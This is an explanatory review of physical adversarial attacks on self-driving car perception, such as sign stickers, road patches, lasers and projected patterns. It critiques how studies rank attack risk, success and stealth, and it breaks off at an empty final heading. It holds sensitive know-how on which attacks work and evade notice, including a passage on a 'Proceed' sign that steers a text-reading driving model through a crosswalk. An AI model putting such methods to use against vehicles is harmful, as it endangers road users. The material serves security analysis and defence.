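# Ranking Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles by How Likely They Are to Be Used

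## How a self-driving car can be attacked from outside

In a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Engineers grade these vehicles from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where the software can drive on any road. In their security survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) put Tesla's Autopilot at Level 2, where the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Robotaxis are at Level 4, where the car needs no driver but operates only on certain roads and in certain conditions.

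All of these cars perceive the road through sensors that face a public street, where anyone can stand. Since 2017, researchers have shown that a person on that street can make the software report a nonexistent pedestrian or miss a real car. In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) of the University of California, Irvine, collected 56 papers on such attacks and ranked the methods by how likely anyone is to use them in real life.

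### From the sensor to the brakes

A camera records light as a flat colour picture. It is cheap, and it is the sensor a self-driving car uses to read road signs and traffic lights. But a single picture doesn't directly measure distance, and poor light reduces its quality.

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out infrared laser pulses and detects their echoes. Each echo gives the position of one point, and together the points form a point cloud, a three-dimensional outline of the car's surroundings. Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* gives a range of up to 300 metres. Radar works similarly but uses radio waves. It measures speed as well as distance and keeps working in fog and rain, but produces a much coarser picture than LiDAR.

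Manufacturers use different combinations of sensors. Tesla's Autopilot relies mainly on cameras, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, by Chi, Msahli and colleagues. The sixth-generation system of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, according to Automotive Dive. Waymo (2026) describes the LiDAR and radar partly as a backup for when a camera's view is limited.

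The perception stage turns all this data into a description of the road and what is on it. The planning stage uses that description to predict how other road users will move and to pick a path and a speed. The control stage then operates the steering, throttle and brakes. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK*, a later survey with the same short title, that each stage treats the output of the one before it as correct, so an error in perception can end up affecting the braking.

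Shen and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stop sign at a junction. The detector examined 20 frames a second. The software accepted the sign after detecting it in four frames, and dropped it only after 40 frames in a row (two seconds) without a detection. The planner began to slow the car when the sign came within braking distance, which it calculated from the car's speed, assuming a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared (about 18 metres at 25 miles an hour). An attacker therefore gains nothing by disrupting detection in only a handful of frames. If the detector misses the sign all the way to the junction, the car drives through, even though planning and control are working correctly.

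Combining several sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion, makes this harder. In one common form, the software accepts an object when its camera and LiDAR outlines overlap closely enough. Fusion helps a lot with the parked car, because LiDAR and radar can detect a large solid object without the camera. It helps less with the stop sign, whose meaning is in its colour and lettering. A detailed digital map may already list the sign, though, which it can't do for a car parked that morning. Khan and colleagues warn that fusion also gives attackers a new target, the rules that settle disagreements between sensors. They found few studies of that weakness and demonstrated it themselves only in simulation.

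### Adversarial examples on a screen and on a street

Perception in self-driving cars relies mostly on machine-learning models, which are well known to make mistakes when a picture is slightly altered. Suppose a model *f* gives a picture *x* its correct label *y*, so that *f(x) = y*. An adversarial example is an altered picture *x + δ* for which *f(x + δ) ≠ y*, even though the change *δ* is no larger than some small limit *ε*. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it gives a particular wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. To find *δ*, the attacker usually calculates how a small change in each pixel affects the model's error, then shifts the pixels in the directions that increase it.

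A digital attack edits the pixels of an image or the points of a point cloud, so using one on a moving car would require access to the car's data. A physical adversarial attack instead changes the scene, or the light, sound or radio energy that reaches the sensor. Because physical attacks need no access to the car's internal systems, *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), a policy brief that accompanies their longer study, treats them as the most practical threat.

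Attacks that work on digital images are hard to reproduce on a real road. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the obstacles. The distance and angle between camera and sign keep changing, the attacker cannot control the background, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. A change too faint for a person to notice may also be too faint for the camera to record, so the small limit *ε* mostly no longer applies. The alteration has to be visible, and the attacker hopes that passers-by will not find it suspicious.

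Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. A sign-reading model then read it as "Speed Limit 45" in every image from their laboratory test and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. Their model was a classifier, which only has to name a sign in a picture already cropped to it, whereas a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that Lu and colleagues responded by showing that the altered sign did not fool the best detectors of the day. But in 2018, according to Shen and colleagues, two papers demonstrated physical attacks that did fool camera-based detectors.

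### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

Chakraborty and Chen sort attackers' aims into hiding, creation and misclassification. In a hiding attack, the perception system fails to report an object, so the car runs a stop sign or plans a path through a parked car. In a creation attack, the system reports an object that does not exist, such as a parked car in an empty lane, and the vehicle brakes for it. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes a creation attack that uses posters made to look like road surface. In a misclassification attack, the system detects an object but mislabels it. For example, it labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, or labels a parked car as a pedestrian, which makes the vehicle brake hard.

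Some attacks fit this scheme badly. Shen and colleagues describe attacks on object tracking, the software that follows a detected object from frame to frame. These attacks make the software place a car parked at the roadside in the driving lane. The car is real and correctly labeled, but its position is wrong.

Attackers also differ in how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including the model's internal values and the sensor settings. A grey-box attacker lacks some of this knowledge, typically the internal values, but may still be able to see how confident the model is in each answer. A black-box attacker can see none of the internals. Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed, 66.7% assumed white-box knowledge, 24.1% grey-box and 9.3% black-box.

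On a real street those proportions should be reversed, because manufacturers keep their models confidential. Eykholt and colleagues defended the white-box assumption by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close approximation of the model. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs an adversarial example against an available model and tries it on one that is unavailable. Some attacks, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, need no model at all. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks were mostly confined to cameras, while LiDAR and radar attacks tended to rely on white-box assumptions, though Shen and colleagues count at least one LiDAR attack that needs no knowledge of the model.

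### The eight attack classes

Chakraborty and Chen searched leading publications in security, computer vision, machine learning and artificial intelligence from 2017 to 2023. They kept physical attacks on perception that need no access to the inside of the car. Most of the research is on perception, which was the target of more than 86% of the work in an earlier survey by Shen and colleagues. Cameras accounted for 60% of that share. Chakraborty and Chen grouped the attacks in the 56 papers they selected into eight classes, according to the physical means used.

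2D printed images are ordinary pictures of road objects on paper or a poster. The attacker only has to place one in a camera's view, because a system that relies on cameras alone has trouble telling a flat picture from a solid object. An example would be a life-size photograph of a parked car propped up in the lane.

2D patches also act on cameras, but they carry a pattern that the attacker computed to mislead the model. The attacker sticks the patch to a real object, as Eykholt and colleagues did with the stop sign. Many patches look like coloured noise, but more recent ones are designed to look natural.

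Coated camouflage stickers extend that pattern over an object's whole surface. To disguise the parked car from cameras, the attacker would have to cover all of its bodywork. The effect would then no longer depend on one small patch being in view, and these coatings are meant to cause an error from any angle or distance.

Adversarial 3D objects can mislead LiDAR as well as cameras because they work through their shape, which LiDAR measures directly. The attacker makes a solid object in a computed shape, often with a 3D printer, and leaves it on the road or on a vehicle, such as on the roof of a parked car.

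Light projection attacks cameras with visible light. The attacker projects an image onto the road or an object, or shines light towards the lens to produce flare. Projecting a stop sign onto a bare wall, for example, would be a creation attack.

An attacker can shine a laser or infrared light directly into a car's sensors, and people nearby generally cannot see the beam. Pulses fired at a LiDAR change the distances it measures, so it detects points where there is no object. An attack on a camera can exploit the chip's row-by-row readout of each image. Both attacks require precise aim, often at a moving car.

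An attacker can use sound to blur the picture from a camera with image stabilisation. These cameras contain a small motion sensor, and sound directed at it makes the stabiliser correct for a shake that never happened. The detector may then mislabel a parked car.

Chakraborty and Chen give an example of electromagnetic interference with LiDAR. The attacker generates an electromagnetic field near the self-driving car, which induces a voltage in the circuits that time the laser's echoes. This distorts the point cloud, including the outline of the parked car.

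None of the eight classes covers radar spoofing, the sending of false radio echoes, although Chakraborty and Chen include it in their scope. Khan and colleagues include seven studies of attacks on radar alone, so a lack of research does not explain the omission. A manufacturer that relies on radar will find little guidance in the ranking. The policy brief also mentions eight classes in its text but lists only seven in its table, leaving out 3D objects.

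The number eight depends partly on how attacks are grouped. Chi and colleagues reviewed 51 attacks and also sorted them into eight forms, but they grouped projectors and lasers together as optical methods and included staged traffic scenes and false radar echoes. Khan and colleagues divided 48 studies into 20 methods.

Dozens of attacks have worked in experiments, and no single fix stops them all. About three quarters of the studies that Khan and colleagues examined offer either no defence or one specific to the attack studied. Manufacturers have a limited number of engineers, and regulators can write only so many tests at a time, so they have to decide which attacks to address first, such as stickers on a stop sign or a laser pointed at the LiDAR. The success rates in papers are little help with that decision, because failed attacks are seldom published.

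## Likelihood of use, chance of success and harm

An experiment's success rate measures how often an attack works once someone tries it, not how many people will try it or how badly anyone will be hurt. In ordinary speech, "risk" covers all three, but researchers often use the word to mean different parts of this.

### Three quantities behind one word

Suppose people try a certain attack *N* times a year in some city. A fraction *p* of the attempts succeed, and each success does harm *H* on average, counted in injuries or in money. The harm to expect in a year is then

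*expected harm = N × p × H*

Readers can't interpret a ranking of attacks without knowing which quantity it ranks, because different quantities can produce different orders. Suppose people put a certain sticker on road signs 200 times a year and it works 1% of the time, while someone fires a laser at a car once a year with a 60% chance of success. On average, the sticker would produce two successful attacks a year and the laser 0.6. But the laser may still do more harm if it usually causes a collision and the sticker usually makes a car miss a speed limit.

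Chakraborty and Chen rank attacks by likelihood of use, which they call daily-life risk and which concerns only *N*. Their main example of a low daily-life risk is a laser attack with a high success rate in experiments. They conclude that few people would use it because the equipment costs around $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street. Their scores do not include harm. Their definition also specifies no time period or group of attackers, so readers can use the scores to compare classes of attack but cannot convert them into attempts per year.

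Security guidance usually defines risk more broadly, as likelihood combined with impact. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) calls this the classical approach and cites guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In that definition, likelihood means the likelihood of a loss event, which is a successful attack, so it combines *N* and *p*. The automotive standard ISO/SAE 21434 also rates both the impact and the ease of an attack.

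Some definitions of risk leave out how often anyone attempts an attack, which Chakraborty and Chen measure. For example, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines attack risk as *p × H*, the probability of success times the severity of the result. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), which concerns AI agents, does, however, have separate factors for the frequency of a threat, its exploitability and its severity. It puts anything that makes an attack harder in a divisor, so that nothing is counted twice.

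None of these definitions is wrong. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) argues that a scenario, a likelihood and a consequence amount to "risk" only after the analyst has chosen particular meanings for likelihood and consequence. A score based on one definition can mislead readers who assume it uses another. For example, the Irvine ranking puts first the attack class its authors think people are most likely to try, which may not be the one most likely to kill somebody.

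### From a missed frame to a missed stop sign

The value of *p* depends on what counts as success. At the model level, researchers usually count the video frames in which a detector is wrong. At the system level, an attack succeeds only if it changes what the vehicle does, for example by making it drive through a stop sign.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how hiding a stop sign from a detector affects a car's driving. They printed stop signs with patterns from three published hiding attacks and filmed them at the roadside from distances of 45 metres to 4 metres. They ran four detectors on the video to get a detection rate for each stretch of road. They then simulated a car with its own tracking, planning and control, and removed some of its detections of the sign to match the measured rates.

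The most effective attack hid the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over all distances. But in ten simulated runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line.

The distances at which the attacks worked explain this result. At 30 miles an hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the software was already tracking the sign when the car had to brake. The 71.2% average also overstates how well its attack worked, because it gives equal weight to five distance bands beyond 20 metres, where that detector missed even an unaltered sign. Over the distances that mattered for braking, that attack hid the sign only 33.1% of the time.

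The zero is not a general result, though. It depended partly on how long the tracker keeps a sign that the detector has lost. At 35 miles an hour with gentle braking, one of the same attacks caused violations in 50% of runs when the tracker dropped a lost sign after five frames, and in 20% when it dropped the sign after six. With hard braking it caused none. When the team redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter to the whole vehicle, the average violation rate rose to about 70%. They also simulated an older attack that uses a patterned T-shirt to hide a pedestrian, and the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs without any redesign. An attack with a high misdetection rate can therefore leave the driving unaffected or cause a fatal crash, and only a test of the full system can show which.

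### Tests on four commercial cars

The simulated car used software that anyone can inspect, unlike the cars people buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four commercial car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. All came from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers do not say which manufacturer each result belongs to.

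The researchers tested only hiding attacks, under black-box conditions, using the three published methods that had already worked as transfer attacks in physical tests. They computed each method's patterns with two public detectors, which gave six altered stop signs and six altered 25-mile-an-hour signs. Of the four cars, one reads both kinds of sign, one reads only stop signs and two read only speed limit signs. This gives five pairings of car and sign with six patterns each, or 30 combinations.

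On sunny afternoons, the team drove past each sign three times at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a parking structure. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. The other two worked every time, and both involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models. Ranking the methods by their published rates would also have been wrong, since the method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car and the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

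Two of the patterns worked every time against one car's stop-sign reader, and everything else failed. The 6.67% average is therefore not the chance that any actual attacker faces. An attacker who sticks a pattern on a public sign can't choose which car models drive past, so the chance of success depends mostly on the mix of traffic.

The individual zeros are less certain than the overall result. An attack that worked on 30% of approaches would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The original researchers had not released their code, so the team had to rebuild the attacks. Poor copies probably don't explain the failures, because under the original test conditions two of the rebuilt attacks came within a few percentage points of their published rates and the third did better. The claim that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United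 States in 2023 is weaker, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested one model from each of four. The tests also recorded only what appeared on the display, so they don't show how a car that brakes for signs by itself would have behaved.

### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

A feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation may partly explain the failures. Once the software has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed it. To test for this, the team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away for up to a minute. Then they drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps an object for about three seconds at most after losing sight of it.

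In a car with this memory, a single correct detection defeats a hiding attack. To see how much difference that makes, divide the car's approach into *m* moments, each just long enough for the software to detect and store a sign. Suppose the attack fools the detector at each moment with probability *x*, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment, so its chance of success is *x* multiplied by itself *m* times, or *xᵐ*. A fake sign fails only if it fails at every moment, so its chance of success is *1 − (1 − x)ᵐ*. If *x* is 50%, the results are:

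| Detection moments (*m*) | Hiding a real sign | Showing a fake sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |

A driver at normal speed has a sign in view for at least two to five seconds, and the cars with this memory could store a sign within one second, so two to five is a realistic number of moments. Two attacks with equal success rates on single frames can therefore differ by more than 90 percentage points in overall success.

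Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to reassess a published method that has both a hiding version and a fake-sign version. Measured frame by frame on the model it was designed for, the hiding version succeeded 87.1% of the time, about three times as often as the fake-sign version. After accounting for memory, they estimated success rates of 45.1% for the hiding version and 87.6% for the fake-sign version.

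The formula probably exaggerates the gap, because the moments are not independent. A pattern that fools a detector at 20 metres has a good chance of fooling it at 15 metres too. In the extreme case, where a pattern fools the detector either throughout the approach or not at all, hiding and faking are equally likely to succeed. Memory also can't fully explain why attacks failed on the commercial cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two of the patterns fooled has it.

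The formula also suggests that the rooftop tests made the attack unusually difficult. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles an hour, compared with about 4.5 seconds at 25 miles an hour. If each moment lasts a second and the attack fools the detector 90% of the time, hiding the sign would work on about 10% of approaches at the lower speed and 62% at the higher one. The success rate on a street could therefore be well above 6.67%, but the team could not safely test this on a roof.

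Later tests of fake signs fit the calculation. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed patterns near two production vehicles. The patterns do not look like road signs to most people, but the vehicles displayed a false speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour or a false warning of children crossing in 97% of runs, with ten runs for each scenario.

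A fake sign that appears on the car's display does not always change how the car drives. It may need to fool the detector only once to appear there, but to stop the car it must also do so early enough. In a full driving simulation, Ma and colleagues found that older fake-sign attacks never made the car stop in ten runs each, while their own did so every time. The older patterns fooled the detector only at short range, when it was too late to affect the car's decision.

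Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote the Irvine ranking and all three of these studies. The studies' results support each other, but confirmation from an unconnected group would strengthen the evidence considerably.

### How concrete the evidence is

Attack research ranges from calculations on a computer to patterns beside a real car, and a success rate alone does not show which of these it came from. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, propose a scale with four levels of concreteness:

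- Level I: researchers have shown a weakness in a kind of AI that cars use, but on an unrelated task such as detecting faces.
- Level II: they have shown it on a task that matters for driving, such as classifying traffic signs.
- Level III: they have also shown it on a vehicle or a similar testbed, in safe conditions.
- Level IV: the weakness has affected an autonomous vehicle on the road.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues graded a selection of published attacks that alter what a car senses, and put four at level II and one at level III. The only entries that reached level IV were incidents that probably had innocent causes.

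The rooftop tests, including the 28 that failed, belong at level III. The scale measures how realistic a demonstration was, regardless of its outcome, so a level III attack can have a lower success rate than a level II attack. The 2023 stop-sign study is harder to classify because it combined footage of real signs with a simulated car.

The levels don't predict use either. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that a weakness can first appear at level III or IV before anyone has studied it at a lower level. Someone can prop up a poster in the road even if no one has published research on that attack.

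### Do attackers avoid what does not work?

The formula treats *N* and *p* as independent, but in practice *p* affects *N*, since people choose an attack partly because they expect it to work. If a method fails on nearly every car, people may hear about it and stop trying, and an estimate of use that ignores success will then be too high.

Chakraborty and Chen list seven metrics that they expect to influence an attacker's choice, including an attack's effectiveness and whether researchers tested it on a whole vehicle, but they scored neither of these two, only three of the others. A deeper difficulty, according to *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018), is that security practitioners mostly discuss risk in terms of an intelligent opponent, whose ability to adapt makes both probability and consequence hard to estimate. Terrorism researchers had already made the same argument.

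For cars, this means a defence that cuts *p* from 50% to 5% would probably also change *N*. Some people would give up, and others would switch to a different attack, which would then become more common. Multiplying the old *N* by the new *p* would miss both effects.

The best reply is that attackers act on the success they expect, which may be far from the success they would get. Someone who chose among the three hiding methods by their published rates would have picked the one at 89.8%, and would have failed on all four commercial cars. The rooftop tests could correct that mistake, but the team didn't name the vulnerable car, so readers still can't tell which car the two successful patterns would work on. Other people may not care much about success. A prankster who puts a sticker on a stop sign loses very little if it affects no cars, but the sticker still counts as an attempted attack.

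This reply is weaker for a determined attacker, who can test the attack. Wang and colleagues tested borrowed and rented cars, and needed a little over two hours for each car model. An attacker who did the same would soon have a better estimate than the literature offers.

The objection is therefore partly right. An estimate of use should include the success that attackers expect, but the success rate that researchers measure belongs in *p*, and using it in both places would count it twice. The Irvine scores include neither. This omission matters more for expensive attacks, because someone about to spend $10,000 on a laser will want good evidence that it works on the target car, while someone with a cheap printed picture can just try it.

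## Stealth

A passer-by who sees someone setting up an attack may call the police before the target car arrives. Even if the attack works, the police may trace the attacker later. Either risk could deter would-be attackers. Chakraborty and Chen made stealthiness one of the three metrics they scored. They define it as how visible the attack setup is, without specifying to whom, and add that a very stealthy attack can escape security measures or monitoring systems for a long time.

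### Who might notice, and what

Someone could notice the altered object, the equipment, the person installing it or the effect on the car. Four kinds of observer matter:

- A driver or passenger sees the object through the windscreen for a few seconds and feels the effect.
- Passers-by have more time and can walk up to the object. They may also see the equipment and the installer, and they may know what the street looked like yesterday.
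- The car's own monitors, such as automatic emergency braking, have only sensor data to work with.
- An investigator arrives afterwards and has recordings and whatever the attacker left behind.

Researchers often consider only one of these observers. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) claims "superior stealth" for a pattern that covers an entire car. But the car blends into the background only in the depth map, the software's estimate of how far away everything is. A person on the pavement would still see the pattern.

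In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), the attacker scratches a camera lens, which shifts the distances the software estimates. None of the three defences tested stopped the attack, and the paper concludes that an effective one probably has to inspect the optics rather than the depth output. The car's monitors may therefore miss the scratch, and an owner who sees it may take it for ordinary wear.

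Stealth also depends on how long the attack stays in place. If each passer-by independently has a probability *r* of reporting it, the chance that nobody has reported it after *n* people have passed is *(1 − r)ⁿ*. If one person in 500 would report a poster, it has a 13.5% chance of going unreported after 1,000 people have passed. If one in 20 would report a laser on a tripod, it has a 36% chance after 20 people. A conspicuous attack that lasts a minute can therefore be safer for the attacker than an inconspicuous one left out all day.

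### High, Medium and Low

Chakraborty and Chen gave each attack class one of three levels:

| Stealthiness | Meaning | Their example | Attack classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Easily goes unnoticed | A printed image that blends in with its surroundings | 2D printed images, 3D objects |
| Medium | Close inspection could reveal it | A camouflage sticker over a whole vehicle | 2D patches, coated camouflage stickers |
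| Low | People quickly spot it | Setting up a projector | Light projection, laser and infrared light, sound, electromagnetic interference |

These levels mostly describe what a passer-by would see. The explanations for printed images, patches and camouflage stickers concern the altered object, while those for projectors and lasers concern the equipment. The levels don't account for drivers, investigators or the installer. Patches and camouflage stickers are both rated Medium, although someone has to put a patch on a stop sign in public but can cover a car with stickers in a private garage. Chakraborty and Chen don't explain why 3D objects are rated High, and a strangely shaped object lying in the road seems likely to attract attention.

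Printed images get a High rating because an attacker can easily disguise one as a roadside advertisement. Everyone can see a life-size photograph of a pedestrian, but few people would wonder what it is for. An attack can be visible and still be stealthy, as long as nobody recognises it as an attack.

In the attack that Chakraborty and Chen describe, the poster stands in front of the vehicle, where an advertisement would look out of place. At the roadside it would look innocent, but a car that detects a pedestrian there may rightly drive on, because people often stand on pavements. Moving the poster towards the lane makes it more effective but also more suspicious. The High rating for stealth therefore seems to fit a roadside poster, although the emergency stop seems to require one in the lane.

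Attacks that use text can also work in plain view. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes tests at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on a driving model that reads words in the scene. The team used simulations and a miniature robotic car. A sign reading "Proceed" could direct the model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. Passers-by could read such a sign without realising that it was meant for a car.

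Shining infrared light from a tripod is rated Low because the equipment is visible, even though the beam is not. That is reasonable for passers-by, although some might take the attacker for a surveyor. The driver sees nothing unusual on the road ahead. Once the attacker has packed up, an investigator has no altered object to find, whereas a poster may still be there. An attacker who mainly fears the investigation might therefore rate the infrared attack as stealthier than the poster.

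Attacks that use invisible radiation don't always require conspicuous equipment. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026) reports that heat sources in the surroundings can make thermal cameras miss obstacles or detect ones that aren't there.

### Why small pixel differences are a poor guide

In the laboratory, researchers usually measure stealth by how much the attack changes the picture. Let the brightness of each pixel run from 0 to 1, and let *δᵢ* be the change in pixel *i* out of *n*. Three common measures, averaged over the pixels where that applies, are

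*L₁ = (|δ₁| + … + |δₙ|) / n*

*L₂ = √((δ₁² + … + δₙ²) / n)*

*L∞ = the largest |δᵢ|*

Pictures that look very different can have the same *L₂* score. If every pixel of a road surface becomes 0.1 brighter, *L₂* is 0.1, and most people would see slightly paler asphalt. If 1% of the pixels go from black to white and the rest stay the same, *L₂* is also 0.1, but those pixels could form a white symbol in the middle of the lane.

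A more basic problem is that these measures compare the altered scene with the original, which a stranger has never seen. A stranger can only compare the scene with what usually belongs there. The photograph of a pedestrian changes many pixels by a large amount but may still pass for an advertisement. Pixel measures also don't account for how noticeable the equipment, the installer and the effect are.

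### The dirty-road patch

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a patch that looks like a road repair with white stains. The patch makes lane-centring software, which normally keeps a car in the middle of its lane, steer the car out of the lane.

They took 40 ten-second clips of real driving, half on highways and half on local roads, and attacked each one to the left and to the right, giving 80 scenarios. They inserted the patch into the images digitally and simulated how OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, would steer. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common figure for a driver's average reaction time. A single setting controlled how faint the stains were:

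| Stealth setting | Attack success rate | *L₂* | *L∞* | Drivers who would take over 2.5 seconds before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 97.5% | 0.045 | 0.201 | Under 15% |
| Middle | 100% | 0.066 | 0.200 | Under 15% |
| Lowest | 100% | 0.109 | 0.200 | Under 20% |

All three patches are equally visible by *L∞*, although the stains are clearly denser at the lowest setting. None of the measures accounts for the patch's size, which was 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. Residents could hardly miss a repair that large appearing overnight, even if its stains were faint.

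The last column comes from an online survey of 100 people with driving experience. They looked at still images from the driver's seat, imagined that the software was steering, and answered whether they would take over. The researchers didn't mention attacks, and they included a clean patch for comparison. At the two stealthier settings, about as many people said they would take over for the clean patch as for the attack patch. At the lowest setting, fewer than 25% said they would take over even one second before the attack succeeded, when the patch was closest.

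The survey measured whether drivers would take over, not whether they noticed anything, and a person can find a patch odd without thinking it dangerous. The researchers also accepted only people who would not take over on the unaltered road, which excluded the most cautious drivers. However, they argue that the true takeover rates would be lower, because real patches would look more natural than the inserted ones and be harder to see on a highway.

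The evidence about passers-by is much weaker. Sato and colleagues relied on the last image, which showed the patch from about 7 metres, a distance they considered roughly that of a pedestrian. More than 75% of people did not find the patch suspicious enough to affect driving, but a pedestrian can stop and look for as long as they like. The researchers also suggested that the people installing the patch could pose as road workers late at night, but did not test whether anyone would believe it.

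The effect didn't need to be stealthy, because in successful attacks the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average, too soon for most drivers to correct it.

### The cruise-control patch

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023) describes an attack on the software that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Malicious software added a digital patch to the camera images around the vehicle ahead, making that vehicle appear farther away. The attack falls outside the Irvine ranking because it needs access to the car's internal systems.

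In simulations without a driver or emergency braking, the attack caused a collision in 99.2% of runs at the highest stealth setting and in 100% at the other two. At all three settings, the largest change to any one pixel (*L∞*) was 0.015 and a standard image similarity score was 0.993. The *L₂* values, 0.086 to 0.184, were larger than *L∞*, which is impossible for an average. The researchers must have calculated *L₂* differently from Sato and colleagues, so it can't be used to compare the two patches.

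In the user study, 30 people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car, watched recorded highway videos on the driver-assistance display, and said whether they noticed anything abnormal that would make them take over. At the two stealthier settings, nobody said they would take over after watching the video, and fewer than 20% said they would after seeing an enlarged still image. The participants also looked at a picture of a printed patch from an earlier study, which an attacker would have to mount on the back of a truck, and 80% said they would take over.

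The 80% is the relevant figure for a street because it is the only one for a patch that a person outside the car could see. It may be too high, since nobody asks drivers on a real road to look for abnormal scenes. The zero is also uncertain. Even if 5% of all drivers would take over, a group of 30 would contain none of them about a fifth of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then added a simulated driver, who noticed the patch if it changed the pixels by more than 15% on average. With emergency braking switched off, 82.6% of attacks still succeeded. The success rate fell to 20.4% when they lowered the threshold to 1%, and to zero at 0.5%. The result therefore depends heavily on how small a pixel change a driver is assumed to notice.

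When emergency braking had its own unaltered camera, it activated in every run, but 48.7% of the attacks still ended in a collision because the speed had changed so gradually that the braking started too late.

### Stripes and checkerboards

A car with two cameras side by side can estimate distance by stereo vision. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how many pixels it has shifted. If the shift is *d*, the focal length *f* (in pixels) and the gap between the cameras *B*, the distance is

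*Z = f × B / d*

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20, 30 and 40 pixels all match about equally well. These shifts correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres, and the software may choose the wrong one.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (22 September 2026) describes an attack based on this ambiguity. Sara Rampazzi's team and researchers at two Japanese universities found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The announcement contains no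 success rates or distances. The team will present the study in November at ACM CCS, a computer security conference.

Judging by other groups' results, plain repetition may not always be enough. In one *DepthVanish* (2025) example, a patch with a simple repeated pattern produced an estimate of 7.1 metres at a true distance of 7 metres. *DepthVanish* reports that adding regular gaps between the repeated textures made the attack much stronger, and that the optimised patches also misled a commercial depth camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) lists block repetition among its three most important features. The Florida team may have used larger patterns or more vulnerable software, but the announcement doesn't make this clear.

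If ordinary stripes do work, they are hard to rate for stealth. Rampazzi notes that such errors can also happen naturally, for example with a fence. Nobody would report a fence, and an investigator would struggle to show that anyone had intended an accident. Projecting the same pattern would lower the rating to Low because of the projector. In *DoubleStar* (2021), light sources 9 metres from a stereo camera likewise created a false obstacle nearby, and a bystander could see the lights, though not the obstacle.

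### What stealth costs the attacker

In both patch studies, fainter patterns were almost as effective as stronger ones. The success rate fell from 80 out of 80 scenarios to 78 in Sato and colleagues' study, and by less than one percentage point in Zhou and colleagues'. But these patches were digital. On a street, a camera may not record faint changes, so the faintest patterns would probably fail first.

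Using fewer pieces of the patch to reduce the installers' exposure lowered the attack's success rate more. Sato and colleagues divided the full patch into 15 pieces. The attack succeeded 93.8% of the time with eight pieces and 76.3% with six.

More conspicuous attacks aren't always stronger. Ismail reports that in the Santa Cruz tests, the word "Proceed" failed in black on neon green but worked in yellow on a darker green.

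### What a user study would have to measure

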